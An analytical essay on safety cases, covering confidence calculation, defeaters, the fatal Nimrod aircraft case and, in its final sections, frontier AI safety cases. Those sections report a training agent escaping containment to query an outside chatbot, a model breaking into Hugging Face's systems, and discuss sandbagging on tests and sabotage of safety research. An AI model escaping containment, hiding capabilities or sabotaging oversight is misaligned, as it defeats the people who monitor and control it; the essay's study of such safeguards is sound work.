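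Bloomfield and Rushby expect any good estimate to lie between the results of these two formulas, but it can be higher than both when the doubts about the claims share a cause. They mention an operating system whose kernel (its central program) keeps tasks apart in time and in memory, which gives two claims. If the only doubt about either claim is a 1% chance that the kernel is faulty, the probability that both are true is 99%. Multiplying the claims' probabilities gives 98.01%, and subtracting the summed doubts from 100% gives 98%.

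The minimum holds only if the reasoning is deductive. If there is also a 5% chance that the argument lacks a necessary premise, the guaranteed minimum falls from 80% to 75%. The manifesto is wrong to say that adding up the doubts is sound even for steps that aren't deductive. For example, we can be certain that today is Tuesday, but that puts no limit on our doubt about whether an aircraft is safe. Rushby's 2015 account, which takes the rule from the logician Ernest Adams, applies it only to deductions.

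The same arithmetic is a problem for the idea of settled facts. Take the tree with 81 bottom claims, and suppose a claim counts as settled once it is 99% likely. Even if all 81 claims pass this test and all forty reasoning steps are deductive, the chance that all the claims are true is only about 44% if they are independent. The top claim would follow from settled facts, but the evidence for it would fall far short of 99%, because deduction preserves the truth of the claims but not their 99% probability.

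Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this with an example in which each step has four premises and confidence falls from 96% at the first level to 85%, 52% and finally 7%. They answer that such figures are very conservative. An aircraft's control software, for instance, corrects its outputs many times a second and has backups, so many small faults do no harm. They use the figures to compare parts of a case, not as the actual probability that the system is safe. This is sensible, but it means a decision-maker can't tell from either the word "sound" or the number how likely the top claim is to be true.

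When the reasoning is deductive, the result depends only on the claims at the bottom, however many levels lie above them, so the extra levels don't cause the fall. More levels can even help, if several small inferences are easier to get right than one large one. Bloomfield and Rushby let analysts multiply the result by a factor to allow for this, though analysts must again use judgement to choose its size.

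If nineteen claims are each 99% likely to be true and one is only 50% likely, the chance that all twenty are true is about 41%, assuming independence. Making the other nineteen certain would raise this only to 50%, so the team should work on the weak one.

### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

More elaborate methods, such as Bayesian networks, can handle claims that depend on one another. Each node in a Bayesian network represents something uncertain, arrows show what depends on what, and a table for each node gives its probabilities. Rushby describes a network for software that has passed both testing and formal verification. The test oracle and the proof both depend on the specification, so the two results are not independent evidence. If the specification is wrong, a faulty program may pass both.

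In Rushby's illustrative table for the tests, a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing with a correct oracle and a 30% chance with a bad one. An analyst can change such figures and see how the conclusion changes. In this network, changing the proportion of successful tests had little effect on confidence in the system and a larger effect on confidence in the oracle. Rushby values these experiments more than the final probability because credible numbers for the tables are hard to find.

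Dempster–Shafer theory lets assessors leave some of their belief uncommitted, for example by assigning 70% to a claim being true, 10% to its being false, and 20% to "don't know". This is useful for assurance, where ignorance is common. The theory also has rules for combining such judgements from several sources.

Both kinds of method have a poor record on whole assurance cases. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, and two used other methods. Graydon and Holloway changed the proposals' own examples and found that all twelve methods could produce implausible results. This doesn't show how often the methods go wrong in practice, but the examples came from the methods' proponents, so they were probably favourable.

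Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods fail because they use a single calculation to judge both whether the argument is sound and how confident to be in it. Assurance 2.0 checks soundness first, calculates confidence only for arguments that pass, and uses Bayesian networks only within individual steps. They think this removes many of the causes of failure, but as of 2022 they planned to test their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples and had not yet done so.

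Few practitioners seem to use Assurance 2.0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence. Neither Bayesian networks nor Dempster–Shafer theory was named more often. The paper still applies Assurance 2.0 because it is one of the most developed methods available, and aims for useful comparisons rather than an absolute probability.

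### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a case. For the software tests, a record of two failures among the 3,000 tests would be a rebutting defeater, because it would contradict the claim that there were none. The discovery that the tests ran on an old version would be an undercutting defeater. It wouldn't show that the current software is unreliable, but it would break the connection between the tests and the conclusion.

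A reviewer can look for defeaters of a deductive step by trying to imagine a situation in which every premise is true and the claim is false. Rushby does this for the claim that high-level requirements correctly represent system requirements. In the warning horn example, the defeater might be a high-level requirement that reads "If the aircraft is below 800 feet with the gear up, sound the horn; else switch on the landing lights." A reviewer who traces the condition back finds it in the system requirements and is satisfied, even though they don't include switching on the landing lights. To exclude this case, "traceable" has to cover what happens under "else" as well as the stated conditions.

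The same search works on inductive steps, and when it succeeds the author usually adds the missing premise. Rushby expects that repeating this will turn most inductive steps into deductive ones, whatever the author believes about logic. Hawkins's challenges work in much the same way, with the same two kinds of defeater. The two camps therefore disagree more about what a finished argument should look like than about how to test one.

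In Assurance 2.0, developers can accept some defeaters without making a repair. For example, if engineers design a system to tolerate two faults, someone can always ask about a third. The developers can accept such a doubt if they consider how likely the problem is and how much harm it could do, and record their decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having a different team write a "countercase", an argument that the top claim is false. That team has an easier job than the one that wrote the original case, because it needs only one strong defeater. But Rushby doesn't want defeaters to replace the positive argument, since the best objections come from people who understand how the system is supposed to work.

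Counting defeaters can overstate confidence in an argument. One proposal measures confidence by dividing the number of defeaters the team has answered by the number it has considered. If a team has answered 40 out of 50, the score is 80%. If it then adds 50 trivial defeaters and answers them all, the score rises to 90%, though the ten serious ones are still unanswered. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It recommends recording how serious each defeater is and why the team included it, and giving reasons whenever the team dismisses one, so that reviewers can check the decision.

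## The Nimrod safety case: structure that failed, and whether structure helps

Serious doubts can also go unanswered even when nobody inflates a score. In 2004, BAE Systems handed over its part of a safety case for the Nimrod, the Royal Air Force's maritime reconnaissance aircraft, with 40% of the hazards still marked "Open". Two other organisations signed off the work. One of the open hazards was a fire started by a hot-air duct, and in September 2006 such a fire destroyed a Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board.

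Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the most likely sequence of events was that fuel overflowed while the aircraft, XV230, was refuelling in the air, then collected in a compartment near one of the fuel tanks, where the duct ignited it. The next most likely source of fuel was a leaking pipe coupling.

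The danger was decades old. BAE's predecessors fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the temperature of the pipes was 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic fire suppression.

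### What the safety case contained

New regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

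The Nimrod safety case concluded that the aircraft was safe. Most of the work below that conclusion was identifying hazards, assessing them and deciding what to do about each. Haddon-Cave complains about "outsized" GSN charts in military safety cases generally, but he does not blame the notation for what went wrong on the Nimrod in either the speech or the review's summary.

In simplified form, the part of the argument that mattered looks like this:

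```
The Nimrod is acceptably safe
└── The risk from every hazard is tolerable
    ├── Hazards that BAE Systems had closed
    └── Hazards that BAE Systems had left "Open"   (40% of all hazards)
        └── H73  Fire started by the hot-air duct
                 at handover in 2004:  "Open" and "Unclassified"
                 later:                "Tolerable"
```

BAE had also left 30% of the hazards "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups, so together they made up less than 70% of the hazards. If the hazards were numbered from 1, there were at least 73 of them and about 30 or more were open, few enough for a reader to go through in an afternoon.

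### Where the argument failed

Engineers had identified and numbered the hazard that destroyed XV230, but had not properly assessed it. The review's summary states that the safety case "missed the key dangers", but this hazard was not a missing branch like hazard H4 in the control system example.

At the handover, H73 was therefore an unsupported claim, which GSN would mark with a hollow diamond. One open hazard was enough to leave the claim "The risk from every hazard is tolerable" unsupported.

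The Ministry of Defence team then dealt with the outstanding hazards and classified H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave found that it did so on a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis". The claim had been unsupported and was now false, but the case would have seemed better to anyone who looked only at the form of the argument.

Both failures had the same background. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A safety case needs a step in this direction:

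every hazard tolerable IMPLIES aircraft acceptably safe

People who already believe the conclusion can easily reason the other way:

aircraft acceptably safe IMPLIES H73 tolerable

Together the two lines form a circular argument. Software that checks diagrams for loops would not find it, because the second line was an attitude among the staff that nobody had to draw.

The flying record was some evidence of safety, but not strong evidence. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year for 30 years without a fire of this kind, that would show with 95% confidence only that such fires happen less than about once in 100,000 flying hours, or once in ten years for this fleet. The aircraft had all three design flaws only from about 1989, and 15 years without a fire at the same flying rate would show only that such fires happen less than about once in five years. By the early 2000s, the Nimrods were also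 getting old, and the RAF was flying them much harder.

### What a step-by-step review could have caught

A reviewer in 2004 could have rejected the case as unfinished without knowing anything about aircraft, because the reports contained hazards marked "Open", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work.

QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports, and the ministry's team did not read them carefully. According to Haddon-Cave, the handover took place during a PowerPoint session. BAE misleadingly implied that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. A diagram with a hollow diamond under every open hazard would have been harder to misread than a stack of reports, though BAE would still have chosen which slides to show.

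Once H73 had been rated "Tolerable", a reviewer needed to know about the aircraft to challenge the rating. Fuel leaks had been common in the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, while the ministry's team was still working on the case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. A reviewer who asked what evidence supported the rating could have cited these facts against it. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, were the most likely to know them, but none of them took part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed.

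Even a good reviewer might not have thought of the overflow during refuelling, because the evidence that made it the most probable cause emerged only during Haddon-Cave's inquiry. But a reviewer who worried only about leaking couplings would still have had reason to ask for changes to the duct or for fire suppression in the compartment, and either could have helped whatever the source of the fuel.

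Someone would then have had to pay for those changes. *The Nimrod Review* describes a defence logistics organisation under huge pressure to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, and a ministry in which financial targets had displaced airworthiness as a priority. A layered argument can show that H73 is unresolved, but it doesn't provide the money for changes or the authority to take aircraft out of service.

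Haddon-Cave concluded that the loss of XV230 would have been avoided if people had prepared the safety case with proper skill, care and attention. Hawkins takes this as evidence that safety cases are crucial to safety, but only if people use them effectively. Haddon-Cave's conclusion is persuasive, given that the hazard was already on the list and a duct had ruptured two years before the accident. It is less clearly evidence for safety cases in particular, because competent engineers could have assessed the same list of hazards under a regime that required no argument.

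The danger existed before anyone started writing the safety case. The safety case did harm by reassuring people who might otherwise have kept looking for hazards.

### Bulk, consultants and pictures

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod case was typical of a regime that had "lost its way". Military safety cases were too long, partly because a thick document helped to justify its price. Outside consultants wrote them, sometimes without having seen the type of aircraft. Cases for old aircraft described the original design and left out decades of wear. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process and paid less attention to whether the case was any good.

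Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard much the same complaints about railway safety cases. One witness, a former railway inspector, said audits tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. Two inquiries found the same faults in different industries, which suggests the faults were common, though neither inquiry measured how often they occurred.

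Haddon-Cave found that safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Dividing a safety claim hazard by hazard encourages this, because a slippery step gets the same size box in the diagram as a fire that could destroy the aircraft. Authors can correct for this by sorting hazards by severity and covering the worst ones in the most detail, but the logic of the argument doesn't require it.

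Haddon-Cave also recommends an article by Kelly about seven "traps" for safety cases. In one of them, a GSN diagram contains the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, with the hazard log as its evidence:

```
All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated
└── Hazard log
```

This is a complete piece of GSN, with a claim and an item of evidence, yet the log might list 40% of the hazards as open. Writing a separate claim for each hazard can prevent this, but the diagram then grows quickly, and Haddon-Cave has seen GSN drawings that were yards long. Kelly also warns that large coloured diagrams can dazzle people, and that the number of boxes doesn't measure the quality of an argument.

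Authors therefore have to be explicit without overwhelming the reader. Lord Cullen advised that a railway safety case need not contain the details of each risk, as long as it points to the methods used and to where the details are. A layered argument suits this well because the top few levels can be short enough for a senior officer to read, with the analysis of each hazard underneath. Somebody still has to read the lower levels, which the people who accepted the Nimrod case did not do.

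Haddon-Cave also objects that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the author starts with the goal of proving the system safe. At this point in the speech he confuses GSN with fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and so does nearly the opposite. But the objection does apply to GSN, where the top goal is usually that something is acceptably safe.

The review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", bringing them in-house and giving front-line crews and maintainers a major role in writing them. McDermid and Kelly similarly thought a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and should show where more work is needed. They also advised against reconstructing, decades later, the safety case that the original developers ought to have written. For an old aircraft, it is more useful to look for hazards in how people fly and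 maintain it now.

The new name was not widely adopted. The UK Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC*, still calls them Air System Safety Cases, but its chapter on common pitfalls draws on both Nimrod and Kelly's traps.

### Confirmation bias

The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's beliefs and discount the rest. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, has argued that safety cases encourage this bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so, and tend to read an ambiguous test result as reassuring.

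Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore safety case regimes in Britain and Australia, replied to Leveson in 2011 in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a real problem and says this is why both regimes rely on a strong regulator to challenge each case. He thinks Leveson neglects the regulator and draws too heavily on the Nimrod example.

The Nimrod case had an independent adviser whose role was to challenge it. Outside challenge is still a sensible remedy, but whether it works depends on the challenger's competence, time and willingness to displease the customer. Wilkinson says that British and Australian regulators have had higher status and salaries than American ones, which may help, but gives no evidence of how much bias they remove.

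Changing what the author has to argue could also help. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers search for defeaters or write a countercase. Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case" has a similar purpose. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed safety cases in six British industries and concluded that healthcare might do best to use them to set out risks rather than to show regulators that safety is acceptable. A hospital that only has to describe its risks has less reason to play them down, though it may still worry about how a long list will look.

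Prescriptive standards have the same problem. As Wilkinson points out, a set of rules implies that whoever follows them will be safe. An engineer who has met every rule can be just as reluctant to look for hazards as one who has finished a safety case.

#### The dispute over accident rates

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". This would be a serious objection to safety cases if the rates were higher and safety cases were the cause. Wilkinson replied that Leveson cites no source and that published figures for the North Sea don't support the claim.

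Those figures can't settle the question in favour of safety cases either. The British offshore regime began in the early 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, but the series Wilkinson cites starts only in the late 1990s, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. Disasters are also rare, and companies made many other changes after Piper Alpha. Minor injuries provide more data, but they correlate poorly with the risk of a major explosion.

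Wilkinson also rejects Leveson's comparison with American nuclear submarines, which follow prescriptive rules. One navy operates a few similar classes of submarine, whereas many companies operate offshore drilling rigs, fixed platforms and floating production vessels. Even platforms that look alike differ in their equipment, so it might be impossible to write equally detailed rules for offshore installations.

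The best evidence Wilkinson offers is a 2003 literature review by a consultancy, the Vectra Group. It found good support for the view that the offshore regulations had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Views were more mixed on whether the regulations improved safety culture, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. But the review covered *perceived* benefits and disadvantages. It shows that many people with experience of safety cases found them useful, but people at BAE, QinetiQ and the ministry might have said the same in 2005.

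### Are safety cases worth the money?

Leveson and Wilkinson agree that there have been few rigorous studies, as do researchers at York, where GSN began. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) warn that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy" without better evidence. They reject some objections, such as the claim that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project, but find the objection about confirmation bias credible.

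They think a safety case should be compared with other ways of spending the same money and effort. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at more than £3 million. To judge whether that was good value, one would have to know what the ministry could have achieved by spending the same money on, for example, inspecting fuel couplings.

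As of 2021, there was no good test of this. The main review that Habli and colleagues found relied on interviews with practitioners and on published literature, little of which was systematic. They judged reports of large projects that had used safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes. Few safety cases are public, companies can't easily share data, and nobody builds the same aircraft both with and without a safety case to compare the results. Habli and colleagues add that the same gap exists for most other safety methods. The lack of evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that safety cases are better than the alternatives, but not to think they are worse.

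They also argue that it would be pointless to test whether safety cases have any effect. Safety cases cost money that companies could have spent on other safety work, so they must have some effect. Researchers should instead compare rival explanations of how a safety case changes what people do. One explanation could be that engineers who have to write an argument notice what they can't support. Another could be that a finished argument makes everyone else stop asking questions. If the first is right, an observer should see engineers finding hazards or changing the design while they write. If the second is right, the observer should see managers and crews asking fewer questions after the sign-off. Both could be true of the same project, as on the Nimrod, where the engineers found H73 and the customer stopped asking questions.

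### Fallacies in three published safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* provides some direct evidence about the quality of arguments in real cases. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two of the researchers independently read each one, marked any reasoning that seemed faulty, and then agreed on a joint list.

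| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Joint list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of bulleted text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

(The joint lists count a fallacy once if both reviewers found it. The reviewers later decided that one of A's three objections to the waste case was mistaken.)

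Many of the fallacies involved premises that were irrelevant to the claim above them. The vertical separation case gave four premises for the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Three stated only that someone had specified various aspects of the training. A training course can have a detailed specification and still teach the wrong things. In the diagram, these three premises look the same as the relevant one.

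One argument in the airspace case divided Europe into regions, each of which was claimed to be safe. It did not cover the handover of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring regions. Dividing a claim by component requires considering how the components interact, and both reviewers noticed that this was missing.

They agreed much less often elsewhere. Only four of the 29 fallacies in the vertical separation case were on both lists, partly because the argument repeated one bad inference many times and A stopped marking it after the first few. But each reviewer also found two ambiguous passages that the other did not. If two people who know about fallacies find such different problems, a review by one person will probably miss a lot.

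The text-only case had far fewer fallacies per page than the two in GSN. The study can't show whether the format caused this, either by making people argue badly or by making bad arguments easier to spot, because the three cases also differ in subject, author and maturity, and both European cases were preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues were not trying to compare formats. To do that, researchers could write one argument both as text and as GSN, plant the same errors in each, randomly assign readers to a version, and measure how many errors they find and how long they take.

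Greenwell and colleagues later compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for, in eight groups such as circular reasoning and omission of key evidence. They started from general lists in the philosophical literature and removed fallacies they thought unlikely to appear in a safety argument, including wishful thinking and deliberate deception. The Nimrod case involved something close to both, but mostly outside the text. People could wish for the aircraft to be safe without saying so in a report, and BAE misled its customer in meetings.

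They also left out errors of formal logic, such as "affirming the consequent", in which someone knows that A implies B, observes B and concludes A. The Flip-It principle for car safety cases, which reads an implication backwards, comes close to this error, so reviewers of safety cases may need to watch for it after all.

### Assurance cases as graphs

A more recent approach has software learn the usual structure of an assurance case. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* uses 46 cases written by people and 217 generated by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024.

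In one experiment, models predicted whether two statements in a human-written case should be linked. Given one real link and one false one, the best model trained only on human-written cases would score the real link higher about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of the model that learns from connections, leaving only the text, the figure fell to 68%, so the connections contain information that the wording alone does not. When they trained the model only on GPT-4o's cases, it scored 67% on human-written ones, which suggests that the two kinds of case have different structures.

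In another experiment, models had to tell whether a person or GPT-4o had written a case. The best models were right 97% of the time, but always answering "GPT-4o" would have been right 85% of the time, because 61 of the 72 test cases came from GPT-4o. The generated cases came without links, so the researchers prompted GPT-4o to add them afterwards. They acknowledge that the models may have learned to recognise the effects of that prompt instead of how GPT-4o reasons.

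The researchers also compared GPT-4o's cases with human-written ones for the same systems. They report that GPT-4o reproduced the content more reliably than the structure. It matched 75% to 99% of the human statements, but its links scored only 0.18 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The content figures are too high, however, because the matching method, as they define it, pairs as many statements as possible even if they have little in common. A case can therefore score well just by containing enough statements.

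The researchers use these models to study structure and say that the models do not directly assess the quality of a case. A predicted link doesn't show that one statement supports another well. In the Nimrod case, "The risk from H73 is tolerable" belonged under "The risk from every hazard is tolerable", and a perfect model would have put it there even though the claim about H73 was false.

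## Frontier AI: from reports on tests and safeguards to a tree of claims

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have begun to adopt safety cases too. OpenAI published a set of early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026. It wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, though for now OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

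The guidelines have three headings. The middle column follows Bu Shuqing's (卜淑情) summary in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press report. The last column is a guess, because the headings name kinds of material rather than claims.

| Heading | Material | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safeguards | Checks on training data and scoring, isolation of the model, monitoring | This training run is unlikely to cause serious harm |
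| Operational practices | A dissent report, vetoes for senior staff, access for auditors | Competent people have challenged the argument for this run |
| Incident investigations | Experiments to find the cause, progress updates, public disclosure | The causes of earlier incidents no longer affect this run |

### What the three headings leave out

The technical safeguards include monitoring, alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, and containment, which limits what the model can reach. The headings don't show how the three combine. If a run is safe only when all of them work, one failure removes support for the safety claim, but the claim may survive if each safeguard is a backup for the others.

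The difference mattered in an incident eight days before the guidelines appeared. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese press report, an AI agent in training got past its containment on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. Monitoring worked after containment failed, but a claim that the run was still safe needs an argument that two and a half hours was soon enough.

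The evidence for the claim "We can stop a run before it does harm" would fall under all three headings. Alerts and deadlines for answering them are technical safeguards, plans for pausing runs when someone discovers a new flaw are operational practices, and the record of what happened on 20 September belongs with the investigations. Sorting the material this way, as with the artefact folders in aviation, doesn't show what it proves together.

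One rule automatically pauses a run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This supports the claim that someone looks at every such alert, but not the claim that they stop the run in time. On 20 September, someone was looking at the alert within minutes.

The operational practices mostly support confidence claims. To write the dissent report, another member of the team must look for flaws in the safety case and estimate the risk separately. This resembles the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The training team must reply to the report. Then a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any of them can veto the run. These practices make a bad argument less likely to pass, but an approved run can still be dangerous.

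Investigations of past incidents support the case for a new run only if the investigators found the real cause and the new run doesn't share some other problem with the old one. The guidelines come closer to a hierarchy of claims in how they treat misaligned models, which pursue something their developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of such a model, which may have written another model's training data or scored its answers. A list of these uses shows which other models to re-examine. It would also show which claims to reopen if developers had written those claims down.

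### What OpenAI had in place by November

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. By then, it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. The document is arranged by these stages instead of by type of safeguard. The table follows the summary in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Where the model is | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
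|---|---|---|
| Research | In an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Outside isolation, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | With customers | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

This arrangement contains part of an argument, because OpenAI gives a reason for the first row. It does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation during research. A reviewer can then ask what changes before the second row, where preventing harm depends much more on alignment.

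OpenAI says a model must first pass tests of its alignment and of how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had already announced a compulsory alignment test for a model called Astra. The case for the second stage therefore needs a step from "The model behaved well in our tests" to "It will behave well with access to our source code". A table of stages shows where that step belongs but doesn't include it.

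OpenAI also built a central system that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time people take to decide on the order. OpenAI has removed that delay for one kind of incident by having the job stop automatically when a model reaches the internet during research.

### An argument from inability

Researchers had drawn trees of claims for AI two years earlier. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic, and Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. The template uses CAE, and its top claim is about risk. Below that are risk models, which describe who might cause what harm with the AI's help, then proxy tasks, which stand in for crimes that testers can't actually commit, and finally test results.

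Here is one branch. The order of the levels is the template's, but the water company and the test result are inventions.

```
The AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk
├── It doesn't enable a novice to shut down a water company
│   └── It can't break into the company's control network
│       └── It can't do the proxy task (break into a copy of the network)
│           └── Test results: 100 attempts, no successes
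└── (other risk models)
```

The top step needs a complete list of risk models, just as the control system needed a complete list of hazards. The next step down assumes that the novice can't shut the company down without breaking into the network, and can't break in without the AI. That step fails if an employee might hand over a password.

The proxy step can be almost deductive if the testers choose a task that is no harder than the real one:

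real break-in possible IMPLIES proxy task possible

If the model can't do the proxy task, it can't do the real break-in either. Testers who are unsure can add a margin of safety by making the copy easier to attack.

The weakest step is the lowest one, from "It failed 100 times" to "It can't do it". Suppose the model succeeds once in 200 attempts on average. It then has a 61% chance of failing all 100 tests, but an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 99% chance of at least one success. More tests would reveal this, but not whether a determined user could get better results with better tools or instructions, or whether the model recognised the test and held back. The case therefore needs another subclaim, that the testers got as much out of the model as any attacker could, and this is hard to support because attackers keep learning.

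*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found a fault elsewhere in the template. One of the template's claims is that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, which it supports directly with evidence instead of with an argument. CAE allows this, but the claim covers attacks that nobody has thought of. A test result is far from enough to establish it, and SCSC would call the step from evidence to claim a leap of faith.

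An inability argument is attractive because it needs little other support, but it holds only while the model lacks the capability in question. If a model can't do something, it doesn't matter whether it is well aligned or whether the safeguards work, and nobody has to understand how it works inside.

### When the model passes the test

If a stronger model succeeds at the proxy task, the claim that it can't carry out the real attack loses its support. The claim may still be true, because the proxy task may have been much easier than the attack. The developer can try to restore the support with a harder test, but the testers may eventually run out of harder tests.

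METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reached this point with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that conclusion rested partly on less direct evidence, namely the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

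Those tasks covered software and research. For cyberattacks, the top claim may no longer be true of the strongest models. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer in this position has to argue that safeguards or access restrictions keep the risk acceptable. That argument requires new branches with new evidence, and a better proxy task can't replace them.

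The Hugging Face incident also involved an inability argument that apparently nobody had written down. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The decision depended on a premise like "This model is not capable enough to need monitoring". If that premise had been a claim in a safety case, a reviewer could have asked what tests supported it. We can't know whether those tests would have measured the model's capabilities correctly.

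OpenAI then required monitoring for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as a model called Sol. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed, which is a good reason not to run it on every model. But the new rule still depends on the assumption that less capable models can't do much damage.

### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes much closer to an explicit argument than OpenAI's guidelines do. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including an internal one that was slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm is low and argues for this with eight numbered claims, several of which have numbered subclaims.

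The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how the claims fit together. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds, depending on whether there is already reason to think it exists and, if not, whether it would be pervasive or context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment affects a wide range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss. For each kind,

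risk = likelihood × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

and the three results are added together.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | (see left) | Low (Claim 5) |

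The step from the table to the total is deductive. Every case of misalignment is either known or unknown, and every unknown case is either pervasive or context-dependent, so the rows cover every case. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an "accounting identity" and doubts that it is a useful way to think about the situation, since nobody can measure the quantities. That is a fair complaint about the numbers, but the table still helps a reviewer see which claim to attack. Someone who thinks Anthropic's safeguards are weak should object to Claims 5 and 6. That objection doesn't affect Claim 3 unless the claims are connected in some other way.

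The table covers only eight "pathways" to catastrophe, such as models sabotaging safety research or tampering with their successors' training data, and only unintended misalignment. Claim 7 is that this list is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Claim 7 plays the same role as "H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards" in Rushby's version of the control system. Anthropic deserves credit for making it a claim with its own section instead of a side assumption, but the support for it is thin. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* paraphrases that support as, roughly, that Anthropic tried its best to think of pathways and found these.

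Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7 because Anthropic knew the eight pathways when it designed its defences, so its success against them is weak evidence of how it would cope with something unexpected. This is a better reason than the possibility of a ninth pathway. Mowshowitz also points out that the threat model covers only harm that a model does on purpose, not honest mistakes or sloppy work. In Mowshowitz's view, much of what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was incidental damage by models pursuing other goals, which even a complete list of deliberate pathways would leave out.

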